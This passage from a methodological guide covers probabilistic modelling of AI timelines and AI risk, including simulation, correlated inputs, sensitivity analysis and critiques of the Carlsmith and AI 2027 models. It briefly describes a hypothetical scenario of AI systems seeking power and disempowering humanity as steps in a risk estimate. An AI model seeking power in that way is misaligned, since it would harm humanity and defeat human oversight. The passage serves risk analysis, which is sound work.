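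Updating the model for better AI systems is easier, up to a point. The "state of the art" results describe systems from 2025, but a user can enter a newer system's benchmark scores and run the network again without consulting the experts. Once a system solves the hardest tasks in the model, the network gives the same estimate for every more capable system, so the modeller has to choose harder tasks and go back to the experts. New benchmark scores also don't update the baseline, which becomes outdated as criminals change their methods and defenders adapt.

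## Running the model when inputs are uncertain and related

The May 2028 date for the Automated Coder was calculated from a single value for each input. SaferAI instead estimated cyberattack losses with Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with new, randomly drawn inputs each time. This shows how uncertain the result is, but the simplest form of the method assumes that the inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true of AI scenarios.

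### Simulating the uplift model

Suppose a modeller has settled on these distributions for the uplift model:

| Input | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| *u*, present uplift | 2 | 1.3 to 4.3 |
| *d*, doubling time in months | 5 | 2.5 to 10 |
| *U*, uplift at the milestone | 20 | 10 to 41 |

The curves are lognormal, fitted to uplift minus 1 for *u* and *U*. The simulation then works as follows:

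1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each input and treat it as a percentile. A draw of 0.30 for *d* gives 4 months, because 30% of the distribution lies below 4 months. Draws of 0.80 for *u* and 0.60 for *U* give 2.9 and 22.
2. Put the three values into the formula. Here the wait for an Automated Coder is 14 months.
3. Store the answer and repeat, perhaps 10,000 times.
4. Sort the answers and summarise them.

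With these inputs, the median wait is about 21 months and the mean is 23. The mean is higher because a few runs have very long waits. The middle 90% of runs give waits of 8 to 47 months, and 74% of runs reach the milestone by the end of 2028.

The right summary of the model's runs depends on the decision. A company that pays its engineers every month until the milestone should budget for the mean wait, since total cost rises with each month. A government that wants rules in place before the milestone needs the probability that it arrives by a given date. If some runs never reach the milestone, the mean is infinite, but the median and the probability of arrival by a given date are usually still meaningful.

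Estimating the probability of a rare outcome requires many runs. If the true probability is 1%, a simulation of 10,000 runs will usually give an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of it, but a simulation of 100 runs has a 37% chance of never producing the outcome. Extra runs reduce this random error but not the error from a badly chosen input.

### Why it matters that inputs are related

Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and the modeller thinks the probability of each step is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, which averages 10%. If the two probabilities are independent, the joint probability is 0.01% a quarter of the time, 0.19% half of the time and 3.61% a quarter of the time, and its mean is 1%. If the two probabilities are always both high or both low, the joint probability is either 0.01% or 3.61%, and its mean is 1.81%.

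The difference is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together:

mean of (x × y) = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance

Each step is always 9 percentage points above or below its average. When the two steps move together, their covariance is 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81%. If one were always high when the other was low, the covariance would be −0.81% and the mean would be only 0.19%.

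The effect grows with the number of steps. If each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, the product of the six probabilities averages 1.6% when they are independent and 27% when they move together.

Asking experts for conditional probabilities does not remove this problem. The probability of step B given step A accounts for A having happened, but the modeller may still be unsure what the conditional probabilities are, and one gap in knowledge can affect several of them. For example, if making AI systems safe turns out to be unexpectedly hard, developers are more likely to deploy a dangerous system, and people are more likely to fail to contain it. Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

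### Three ways to represent a relation

The modeller can add the shared cause to the model. In the two-step example, "safety is hard" would have a 50% chance of being true. Each step would have a probability of 19% if safety is hard and 1% if it isn't. Experts have to name the cause, estimate how likely it is, and estimate the probability of each step with and without it. For six steps and one yes-or-no cause, that means 13 numbers instead of 6. But readers can see why the steps are related, and evidence about the cause changes the probabilities of all the steps at once.

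If nobody can name the cause, the modeller can ask experts how learning the value of one input would change their estimate of another: "Suppose a later study convinced you that the first step has a probability of 19%. What would you now say about the second?" This is hard because experts must imagine being persuaded of something they currently doubt. Six inputs form 15 pairs, so the interviewer can usually ask only about the pairs most likely to be related.

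A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into one joint distribution. It changes only the first step of the simulation. The computer no longer draws the percentiles separately, but makes a high percentile for one input more likely to come with a high percentile for another. Each input keeps the distribution that the experts gave it. The most common type, the Gaussian copula, needs one correlation for each pair of inputs. Few people can judge a correlation directly, but they can answer a question such as "If the first input turns out to be above your median, how likely is the second to be above your median too?" The modeller converts the answer with

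correlation = sin(π × (answer − 0.5))

An answer of 50% gives a correlation of zero, and 75% gives 0.71.

The uplift model's inputs may well be related in this way. Someone who doubts that AI helps much with coding will probably give both a low present uplift, which leaves more doublings to go, and a long doubling time. With a correlation of 0.7 between the doubling time and the number of doublings needed, the median wait stays at 21 months, but the 90% range widens from 8–47 months to 6–58 months. The chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028 falls from 74% to 68%.

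A Gaussian copula can understate how often extreme values occur together. With a correlation of 0.7, when one input is in its top 1%, the other is also in its top 1% only about 27% of the time, and this share keeps falling at more extreme thresholds. If a single crisis could push both inputs to extreme values, it is better to model the crisis as a shared cause.

SaferAI takes a shortcut by drawing all the inputs in a run from one expert. This also preserves the relations between inputs that come from differences in experts' outlooks, but it misses any uncertainty that all the experts share.

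### Carlsmith's estimate and the model built on it

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) shows how much these choices can matter. When Carlsmith first made the report public in April 2021, he gave the six steps of his argument, introduced earlier, the following probabilities by 2070:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced abilities that can plan and understand their strategic position | 65% |
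| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause damage of more than $1 trillion | 65% |
| They go on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's step probabilities is about 5%. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Both figures are one philosopher's view from before ChatGPT. He doesn't seem to have published new values for the steps, so a modeller cannot tell what changed. Doubling either of the two 40% steps would be enough to produce the increase, but so would small increases in several steps.

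Carlsmith also tried low and high values for every step, which gave results from about 1% to 40%. Sampling each step's value from a distribution narrowed this range a little, as one would expect from independent draws, because six low values rarely occur together. He noted that the sampling did not capture some correlations.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* runs the estimates of Carlsmith's reviewers through the same structure. For each of the six steps, it fits a curve to the reviewers' answers on the log-odds scale, then draws from each curve independently. The median risk among the simulated experts is below 1%, compared with 9.15% among the reviewers themselves. Part of that gap probably comes from the independent draws, which can give a simulated expert a high estimate for one step and a low one for the next. Most simulated experts therefore have at least one low estimate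 in the chain, while the real reviewers were probably more consistent.

The article also lets users widen the uncertainty around a single person's answers. As they do, the median result falls from Carlsmith's 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes.

### Froolow's argument that most worlds are low-risk

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which Bates published in 2022 under the pen name Froolow, argued that this fall in the median is good news. Bates, who has a background in health economics, adapted Carlsmith's steps to estimate the risk once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and asked 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk to estimate the probability of each step. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gave a risk of 18.7%.

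Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate how many alien civilisations exist. In each of 5,000 runs, the computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, independently of the other steps, and multiplied the six answers. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% of them gave 50% or more. Bates summarised the results by averaging the log-odds, which gave a risk of 1.6%.

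The method produces so many low results because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. If four steps are at 60% and one is at 10%, the product is 1.3%, and even a sixth step at 100% would not raise it. Bates concluded that the risk is probably low, and that funders should spend much more on finding out whether it is.

In reply to a commenter, Bates compared the problem to buying a house that supposedly has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance, and all the others 1%. The average risk hasn't changed, but the buyer should now find out who did the wiring. If it was the bad electrician, they should rewire or sell, and otherwise they need to do almost nothing.

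But the probability of catastrophe is at least 2.5%, not 1.6%, because the 5% of runs with a risk of at least 50% contribute that much on their own. Commenters made the same point with bets. If your probability of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, you will win 25% of the time overall. A bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose then earns you $5 on average, so it is worth accepting. Averaging the log-odds instead gives a 9% chance of winning, which would lead you to wrongly turn the bet down.

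The expected risk is the mean, and for independent steps the mean of the product equals the product of the means, however uncertain the steps are. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* therefore calls the apparent fall in risk an illusion. It also explains why the method works for alien civilisations. The question there is whether the number of other civilisations in our galaxy is below one, and greater uncertainty about the factors does put more of the distribution below one. Carlsmith's question is about the probability of a single event, which is an average over everything the modeller is unsure about.

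### How much independence contributed

The mean of Bates's runs was 9.65%, but that figure still assumes the parameters are independent. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters." In Bates's example, if simulating a human brain turns out to be the best route to AGI, that affects both when AGI arrives and how hard it is to give it human values.

As a check, a commenter suggested multiplying each respondent's own six answers before averaging across people. When Bates did this, the mean rose to 17.3%, and the log-odds average rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. Missing answers make the comparison slightly inexact, but mixing different people's answers seems to have lowered the estimated risk by almost half, because respondents who gave a high probability for one step tended to give high probabilities for others. Bates thought an error of about 50% was acceptable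 when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more. That is reasonable for a rough estimate, but the error always goes in the same direction when the answers are positively correlated.

Whether to keep these correlations depends on where they come from. If pessimists have a consistent theory of why AI will be hard to control, each person's answers should be kept together, and 17.3% is the better summary. If they are just gloomy and choose high numbers throughout, some of the correlation is noise. The survey data can't distinguish these cases, and the opinions of 42 forum readers don't measure the risk itself in either case.

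Commenters also questioned whether the runs represent possible worlds. One respondent might give a step 50% because its outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Another might say 50% because the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 1% chance of disaster, or hard, with a 99% chance. In the house example, only the second respondent has described something worth investigating, but the two answers look identical in the data. To separate low-risk worlds from high-risk ones, the modeller has to ask survey respondents what distinguishes them, which again requires naming a shared cause.

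The structure of the model also determines the direction of the shift. In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe requires six things to happen. Other researchers expect catastrophe unless people solve several problems in time. If survival requires six successes, the same sampling method makes catastrophe likely in most sampled worlds, because a single low input now lowers the probability of survival rather than catastrophe. A modeller who is unsure which structure is right should run both, because varying the inputs of one model doesn't account for the possibility that the other is right.

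In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a related criticism of what he calls "linear" models of risk. He discusses a model by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne in which several layers of safety stand between humanity and destruction. Grossi argues that, for someone with no evidence either way, the relations between the layers make destruction more likely than it first appears. To take an invented example, four layers that each have a 50% chance of failing would all fail about 6% of the time if they were independent, but 50% of the time if one shared weakness decided whether they held.

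### How feedback magnifies errors in the inputs

In a chain of steps, each input enters the calculation once. In a simulation with feedback, the model uses the same input again at every time step, and its error accumulates. Suppose one expert thinks that an AI company's research output grows by 5% a month and another thinks 7%:

| After | 5% a month | 7% a month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.8 times | 2.3 times | 1.25 |
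| 3 years | 5.8 times | 11.4 times | 2.0 |
| 5 years | 18.7 times | 57.9 times | 3.1 |

Running the model only on the average of the two growth rates understates the mean outcome. Over three years, output multiplies by 5.8 at 5% a month and by 11.4 at 7%, for a mean of 8.6, but it multiplies by only 8.1 at the average rate of 6%. Because growth compounds, raising the rate by one point adds more to output than lowering it by one point takes away.

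The growth rate may change as the company's software improves. In the research loop described near the beginning, two sets of invented elasticities gave a total feedback of 0.92 and 1.06. If algorithmic efficiency starts growing at about 5% a month in both cases, it rises 5.4-fold and 6.7-fold respectively over three years, and about 130-fold and 1,700-fold over ten. Three years of noisy data might not be enough to tell the two cases apart, even though the ten-year forecast depends almost entirely on which is right.

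Balancing loops, by contrast, reduce the effect of uncertainty about growth rates. Suppose a chip shortage limits output to ten times its starting level, and growth slows steadily as output approaches that limit. After six years, initial growth rates of 5% and 7% a month lead to 7.9 and 9.4 times the starting output. Without the limit, output would be 34 and 131 times its starting level. When a balancing loop is strong, the modeller should focus more on estimating the limit than the growth rate.

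Redrawing an uncertain growth rate during a run can also hide the uncertainty. If the simulation picks a monthly rate of 5% or 7% once per run, output after three years is either 5.8 or 11.4 times its starting level. If it picks again every month, fast and slow months mostly cancel out, and 90% of runs end between about 7.4 and 8.9 times the starting level. Monthly draws suit a rate that fluctuates from month to month, but here the experts disagree about a lasting rate, so the simulation should draw it once per run.

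## Finding which inputs drive the conclusion

The simulated waits for an Automated Coder ran from 8 to 47 months, but a modeller can't tell from that range which input is responsible. To find out, the modeller can run a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs and recording how much the result moves. The modeller should also vary the equations, since in some AI models these matter more than any input.

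### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test replaces one input of the uplift model with another published estimate and leaves the other two at Kokotajlo's medians:

| Change | Basis for the new value | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kokotajlo's medians | 21.2 months |
| *u* = 1.04 instead of 2 | METR's study, low end | 44.5 months |
| *u* = 1.7 | Greenblatt's estimate for AI research labour as a whole | 23.8 months |
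| *u* = 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 13.3 months |
| *d* = 3.5 months instead of 5 | Anthropic's surveys, corrected | 14.9 months |
| *U* = 32 instead of 20 | The full AI Futures Model | 24.8 months |

The formula contains *u* only as *u* − 1, inside a logarithm to base 2. Halving (*u* − 1) therefore adds one doubling time to the wait, as does doubling (*U* − 1). With 1 subtracted, the estimates of present uplift range from 0.04 to 3, a 75-fold difference that changes the wait by 6.2 doublings, or 31 months. The two values for the milestone become 19 and 31, which differ by less than one doubling. In this model, the wait depends far more on the disputed evidence about present uplift than on the disputed definition of the milestone.

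The logarithm also makes very low estimates of uplift awkward to use. Lowering *u* from 1.08 to 1.04 adds five months, as much as lowering it from 3 to 2, but hardly any study is precise enough to distinguish 1.08 from 1.04.

This test treats every published figure as equally plausible, although Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. If the modeller instead moves each input across the 90% range used in the simulation, the wait changes by 17 months for *u*, 32 for *d* and 11 for *U*. The doubling time, *d*, now has the largest effect because its published figures are close together but the modeller's distribution for it is wide. Readers therefore need to know which ranges produced a ranking of inputs in order to interpret it.

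### Interactions and the Sobol index

Changing one input at a time also misses what happens when two inputs change together. Lowering *u* to 1.2 adds 11.6 months to the wait, and raising *d* to 10 months adds 21.2. Doing both adds 44.5 months, more than the 32.8 from adding the separate effects, because the extra doublings also take twice as long. In other models, changing one input at a time can miss an input's effect entirely. If either of two safeguards is enough to prevent an accident, switching off only one changes nothing, and a modeller who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters.

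Variance-based analysis avoids this by varying all the inputs at once. The variance of a result is its average squared distance from its mean. The Sobol index, which takes its name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is the share of that variance that one input explains by itself:

S = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

Y is the model's result, X is the input, and E[Y|X] is the average result once X is known. Suppose the doubling time is equally likely to be 4 or 8 months, and the number of doublings still needed is equally likely to be 3 or 6:

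| | 3 doublings needed | 6 doublings needed | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of 4 months | 12 months | 24 months | 18 months |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 24 months | 48 months | 36 months |

The overall mean is 27 months and the variance is 171. The two averages in the last column are each 9 months from the mean, so their variance is 81, and the index for the doubling time is 81/171, or 47%. The number of doublings has the same index. The remaining 5% of the variance comes from the interaction between the two inputs. The total index, a second measure, adds an input's interactions to its own share and is 53% for each input.

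For the uplift model with the distributions from the simulation, *d* explains about 66% of the variance in the wait, *u* 21% and *U* 8%, and interactions explain the rest. A modeller can estimate each input's share by sorting the simulation's stored runs into groups with similar values of that input, averaging the wait in each group, and dividing the variance of those averages by the total variance. If the inputs are correlated, the variance no longer divides into separate shares, because knowing *d* also gives information about *u*.

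Variance gives a lot of weight to very long waits. A government that worries about being caught unprepared should replace the wait with a result that equals 1 if the Automated Coder arrives before some date and 0 otherwise, then recalculate the indices.

### What an input is worth knowing

An input can dominate the forecast and still not be worth studying, if the decision would be the same whatever its value. The expected value of learning an input measures how much better a decision-maker could choose with that knowledge:

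value of learning X = lowest expected loss now − average of the lowest expected losses once X is known

In the table above, the wait is 12, 24, 24 or 48 months with equal probability. Suppose a government can write rules for the Automated Coder by an ordinary procedure that takes 30 months, or by an emergency procedure that costs $10 million more and always finishes in time. If the Automated Coder arrives before the rules, the damage is $60 million. The ordinary procedure finishes too late in three of the four cases, so its expected damage is $45 million, and the government should choose the emergency procedure.

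Learning the doubling time would change the average wait from 27 months to either 18 or 36. The ordinary procedure would still have an expected loss of $60 million if the average is 18 months and $30 million if it is 36, so the government would choose the emergency procedure either way. The information is therefore worth nothing to the government, even though the doubling time has an index of 47%.

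Now suppose the ordinary procedure takes 18 months. It is too late only if the wait is 12 months, so its expected loss is $15 million, and the emergency procedure is still the better choice. But if the government learned that the doubling time was 8 months, it could use the ordinary procedure and lose nothing. Knowing the doubling time would therefore cut its average loss from $10 million to $5 million, so it should pay up to $5 million to find out. A real study would be worth less because it would leave some doubt about the answer.

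*Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling* (Marx, 2026) applies this measure to a network of causes that a language model extracted from a biodefence report. Marx compares it with Birnbaum importance, which is the expected harm if a step happens minus the expected harm if it doesn't. Birnbaum importance identifies the steps worth preventing, which can differ from the steps worth studying that the first measure identifies. To calculate Birnbaum importance properly, the modeller has to switch the step on and off in the model, because comparing runs in which it occurred by chance with runs in which it didn't would bring back the common-cause problem described earlier. Language models also supplied Marx's probabilities, and he advises against basing decisions on his rankings, so the project is useful only as a demonstration of the method.

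### The dispute over the *AI 2027* timelines model

All these tests keep the equations fixed, but a 2025 dispute about the forecast published with *AI 2027* concerned an equation that largely determined the result by itself.

The forecast was for the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI system that could do an AI researcher's job about 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. One of its two methods extrapolated an 80% time horizon from 15 minutes up to a threshold, which one forecaster put at 1.5 months of work and Lifland put at ten years. Each gave roughly a 40% probability to steady doubling and another 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

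titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what the second curve implies. titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one is shorter by a share *a*, then *n* doublings take

time = T × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

However large *n* becomes, the time never exceeds *T*/*a*. With the forecasters' values of 4.5 months and 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months from any starting point. Taking 1.5 months of work as 250 hours, the two curves compare as follows:

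| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |

On the faster curve, an AI system that could do only 15 nanoseconds of human work would become a superhuman coder in under four years. When a Reddit user whom titotal credits entered that starting value into the published code, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because the starting point affected the other runs. The criticism that the curve determined the answer is therefore true of the superexponential runs but not of the whole forecast. However, those runs produced most of the early dates, which made the forecast famous. The modellers had also entered the 10% as an exact number, so their simulation did not show how much depended on it.

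Past data could not settle the choice of curve, because METR's series then had only 11 points. titotal drew six curves, each of which fits some or all of the points if one accepts a plausible story about the rest:

| Assumed growth of the 80% horizon | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s curve, with AI also speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
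| Steady doubling at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration that never becomes infinite | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The first two curves have turned out too fast. Naam used benchmarks to estimate the longest 80% horizon in November 2026 at about 9 hours.

Simple checks would have caught two other problems. The forecasters described their second method as using a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but their simulation used dates they had chosen themselves. Changing the benchmark scores would not have changed the output. When titotal ran the model backwards, the model implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up progress by 3% to 30%.

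Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in a comment under the critique. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, withdrew one of their arguments for superexponential growth, and agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent their model. They promised to state more clearly that they had adjusted the benchmark dates by judgement, and that even the "exponential" runs accelerate once AI speeds up research. They conceded that their choice of superexponential function was fairly arbitrary, but still thought superexponential growth was plausible, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They said that without superexponential growth, their model still gave more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

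Lifland had revised the model on 8 June, eleven days before the critique appeared. The new version treated the 10% as uncertain and let the acceleration start later in some runs. Its median dates were 2029 and 2030, and it gave a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. titotal considered the added uncertainty an improvement but thought the curve was no better justified.

Other commentators disagreed about what to expect of such a model. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the disagreement to how closely a model should match past data, and finds titotal too strict in places. *The practical value of flawed models* defends imperfect models, though its author had also distrusted the superexponential curve and set the curve's probability to about zero in the code.

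titotal was right that a curve with so little support should not have carried so much of the conclusion. But steady doubling is an assumption about the future too, and removing the faster curve altogether would have hidden a real disagreement. The forecasters should have shown the results for each curve separately, next to the probability they gave it.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were citing this disagreement as a reason to look for methods other than time horizons, because the disagreement could lead to "vastly different predictions". They expected the shape of the curve to matter much less for coding uplift, and results from the small uplift model support this. If each doubling of (uplift − 1) took 10% less time than the last, the wait would fall from 21.2 months to 18.0, and if each took 10% more, it would rise to 25.0. The effect is modest because only about four doublings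 remain. If uplift started at *u* = 1.04, nearly nine doublings would be needed, and the same 10% shortening would cut the wait from 44.5 months to 30.4.

### Modelling choices inside a measurement

The choice of equation also affects measurements such as METR's time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests how far other reasonable choices would change them. It concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, 12 hours at 50% success:

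| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Fit a different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 40% lower, at 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 36% lower, at 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Draw a different set of tasks | Often up to twice as high or half as high |

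Together, using only private tasks and correcting for errors in their lengths lower the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published figure. METR estimates the correction by adding more error to the data and extrapolating backwards, so it is very uncertain. The lengths of the longest tasks are especially doubtful because, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have a measured human time, and the rest have estimates.

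The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. METR changed the results so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which it had not really done, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The standard curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted slope gentler. A gentler slope implies more success on very long tasks, where METR has too little data to correct the estimate.

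METR finds that reasonable alternative choices generally give results within its published confidence intervals, which are very wide. But most of these alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent systems, so a modeller who uses the published figures should probably lower the central value and keep the wide range.

Older systems' horizons changed much less, so this error would distort the estimated growth rate, whereas a constant bias would cancel out. Suppose the measured horizon rose eightfold in a year, a doubling time of 4 months. If the latest value should be 40% lower and the earliest is correct, the horizon actually grew 4.8-fold, with a doubling time of 5.3 months.

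### Thresholds in models of AI research

A small change to an input of the uplift model moves the date by a few months, but a small change to an input of the AI research loop can push the feedback above its threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product that has to exceed 1:

loop strength = return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of efficiency

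The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the paper sets the return at 1. The last factor is 6.5, based on the relation between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, which gives the paper's 15% threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

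The paper's 9% estimate of the actual gain comes from spreading the fourfold uplift in Anthropic's staff survey over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. This gives a loop strength of about 0.56, well below 1. The result doesn't indicate an acceleration, even though the fourfold figure is probably too high, which biases this part of the calculation towards one.

But an average can hide a recent rise. Suppose research productivity grew by only 20% over the first 8 of those points, and the rest of the fourfold increase came over the last 8. The recent gain would be about 15% per point, almost exactly at the threshold.

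The return to research could also change the answer. One estimate the paper cites is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Changing only this input would double the return and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing faster than the paper assumes. If research effort grew fivefold a year and efficiency only threefold, the threshold would rise to 22%.

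A modeller should check such changes against other data. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, a factor of 6.5 implies that the index rises by 25 points a year. Epoch AI estimates 14 points. Matching that estimate would require a factor of about 3.7, which puts the threshold back at 13%. The tenfold estimate therefore reverses the paper's conclusion only if capabilities also rise faster than anyone has observed.

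Uncertainty in several factors can still push some runs over the threshold. Suppose the return to research and the gain per point each have a 90% range from half to twice their central values. If their errors are unrelated, about 17% of simulated runs have a loop strength above 1. Reporting that share would be more useful than reporting the average loop strength.

Bottlenecks can weaken a loop after it has passed the threshold. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI helps improve only one of them. Making that one 10 times as efficient cuts the total to 55% of its original level, but making it 100 times as efficient cuts it only to 50.5%. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI agents to robots that help pick apples. The comparison suggests another limit, because progress slows once the robots have picked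 the fruit they can reach. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that, as more work arrives, human review and experimental capacity may let only part of the gain through. Losing a fifth of the gain this way would reduce a loop's strength from 1.2 to 0.96.

This calculation holds computing power fixed, a structural choice that makes acceleration less likely. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of this economic loop adds to that of the research loop, so an economic loop with a strength of 0.44 would bring the total to 1. They do not estimate the economic loop's strength, but the AI Futures Project's past trend of tenfold revenue growth for every 15 index points allows a rough guess. If capabilities caused all of that growth and companies bought chips in proportion, the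 economic loop alone would have a strength of about 1.0. The true figure is probably much lower, because revenue also grew as customers found out about the products. The economic loop is also slower than the research loop, because companies have to build data centres.

The finding that feedback is not yet strong enough therefore applies only to the research loop, and it is tentative even there. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the most uncertain relationship to be how much improvements in AI speed up algorithmic progress.

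### Presenting a result that depends on its inputs

A forecast is easier to challenge if its readers can see which inputs would have to change. For the claim that the Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2028, the uplift model gives:

| Input | Wait across the input's 90% range | Value that delays arrival past 2028 | Chance of such a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d*, doubling time | 11 to 42 months | Above 6.7 months | 24% |
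| *u*, present uplift | 13 to 30 months | Below 1.37 | 8% |
| *U*, uplift at the milestone | 16 to 27 months | Above 53 | 1% |

Each row of the table changes only one input, so the table doesn't show the effect of changing several at once. A doubling time of 6 months or a present uplift of 1.6 would each leave the arrival date in 2028, but the two together would delay it to early 2029.

The modeller should present alternative structures side by side, with the probability they give each one. In the uplift model, uplift could double at a steady rate, double faster or slower over time, or level off at 15, in which case the Automated Coder never arrives. There is no average arrival date if one structure gives "never", but readers can still compare the chance of arrival by 2028 under each structure.

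For a threshold model, the value at which the conclusion changes is often the most useful number to publish, because readers can test new evidence against it. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, a gain of 15% per index point over 16 points would have made research about 12 times as productive. The 12-fold figure from Anthropic's October polls would match that. But the polls are weak evidence, and the figure is for a newer internal model, which probably scores higher on the index and so would need an even larger gain to reach 15% per point.

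## Updating the model when new evidence arrives

Most new evidence bears on several inputs at once. A new measurement of coding uplift, for example, could mean that uplift was higher in August than the modeller thought, that it has grown faster since then, or both. In a simulation, the modeller can update these inputs together by giving more weight to the stored runs that fit the measurement. The AI Futures Project did a version of this in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, and moved some of its forecasts as much as three years earlier.

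### Reweighting the simulated runs

The procedure is:

1. Before the evidence arrives, write down what the model predicts for it.
2. Decide which quantity in the model the observation measures.
3. State how far the observation could be from the true value, including any bias.
4. Give each stored run a weight proportional to the probability of the observation if that run were true.
5. Check how many runs still carry weight.

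A written prediction stops a modeller from deciding afterwards that the model had predicted the result. It also lets people lower their confidence in a forecast before its final date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but criticises the company for not saying what should happen before then. It then sets out what would have to happen in the years up to 2027 for the prediction to be likely.

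Here is the calculation for the uplift model with only five runs, which differ only in the doubling time. All of them start from an uplift of 2 in mid-August 2026 and reach the Automated Coder at 20. Suppose that in mid-February 2027 a study measures an uplift of 4, and that its value for (uplift − 1) could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. On the log scale, that is a standard deviation of about 0.4. Each run then gets

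weight = exp(−gap² / (2 × 0.4²))

where the gap is the distance on the log scale between the measured value of (uplift − 1), which is 3, and the value in that run. Dividing each weight by their total turns them into percentages:

| Doubling time in the run | Uplift in February 2027 | Weight before | Weight after | Wait from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 6.3 | 20% | 13% | 10.6 months |
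| 3.5 months | 4.3 | 20% | 34% | 14.9 months |
| 5 months | 3.3 | 20% | 28% | 21.2 months |
| 7 months | 2.8 | 20% | 16% | 29.7 months |
| 10 months | 2.5 | 20% | 8% | 42.5 months |

The average wait falls from 23.8 months to 20.8. Even the slowest run keeps some weight, because the study is too uncertain to rule it out.

To check how many runs still matter, the modeller calculates

effective number of runs = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

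Here the effective number of runs is 4.0 out of 5. If the study's standard deviation were 0.1, it would be 1.1, and the forecast would depend almost entirely on a single run. A real simulation has thousands of runs, but the same thing can happen if few of them produce values near the observation. The modeller can then draw more runs in that region. If the model produces almost none there, its distributions or equations probably need attention.

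Discarding every run that misses a target is simpler than reweighting. In the example, a modeller who kept only runs within 10% of the measured uplift would retain only the 3.5-month doubling time and get a wait of 14.9 months, almost six months shorter than with reweighting. This filter assumes that the study's measurement cannot be off by more than 10%.

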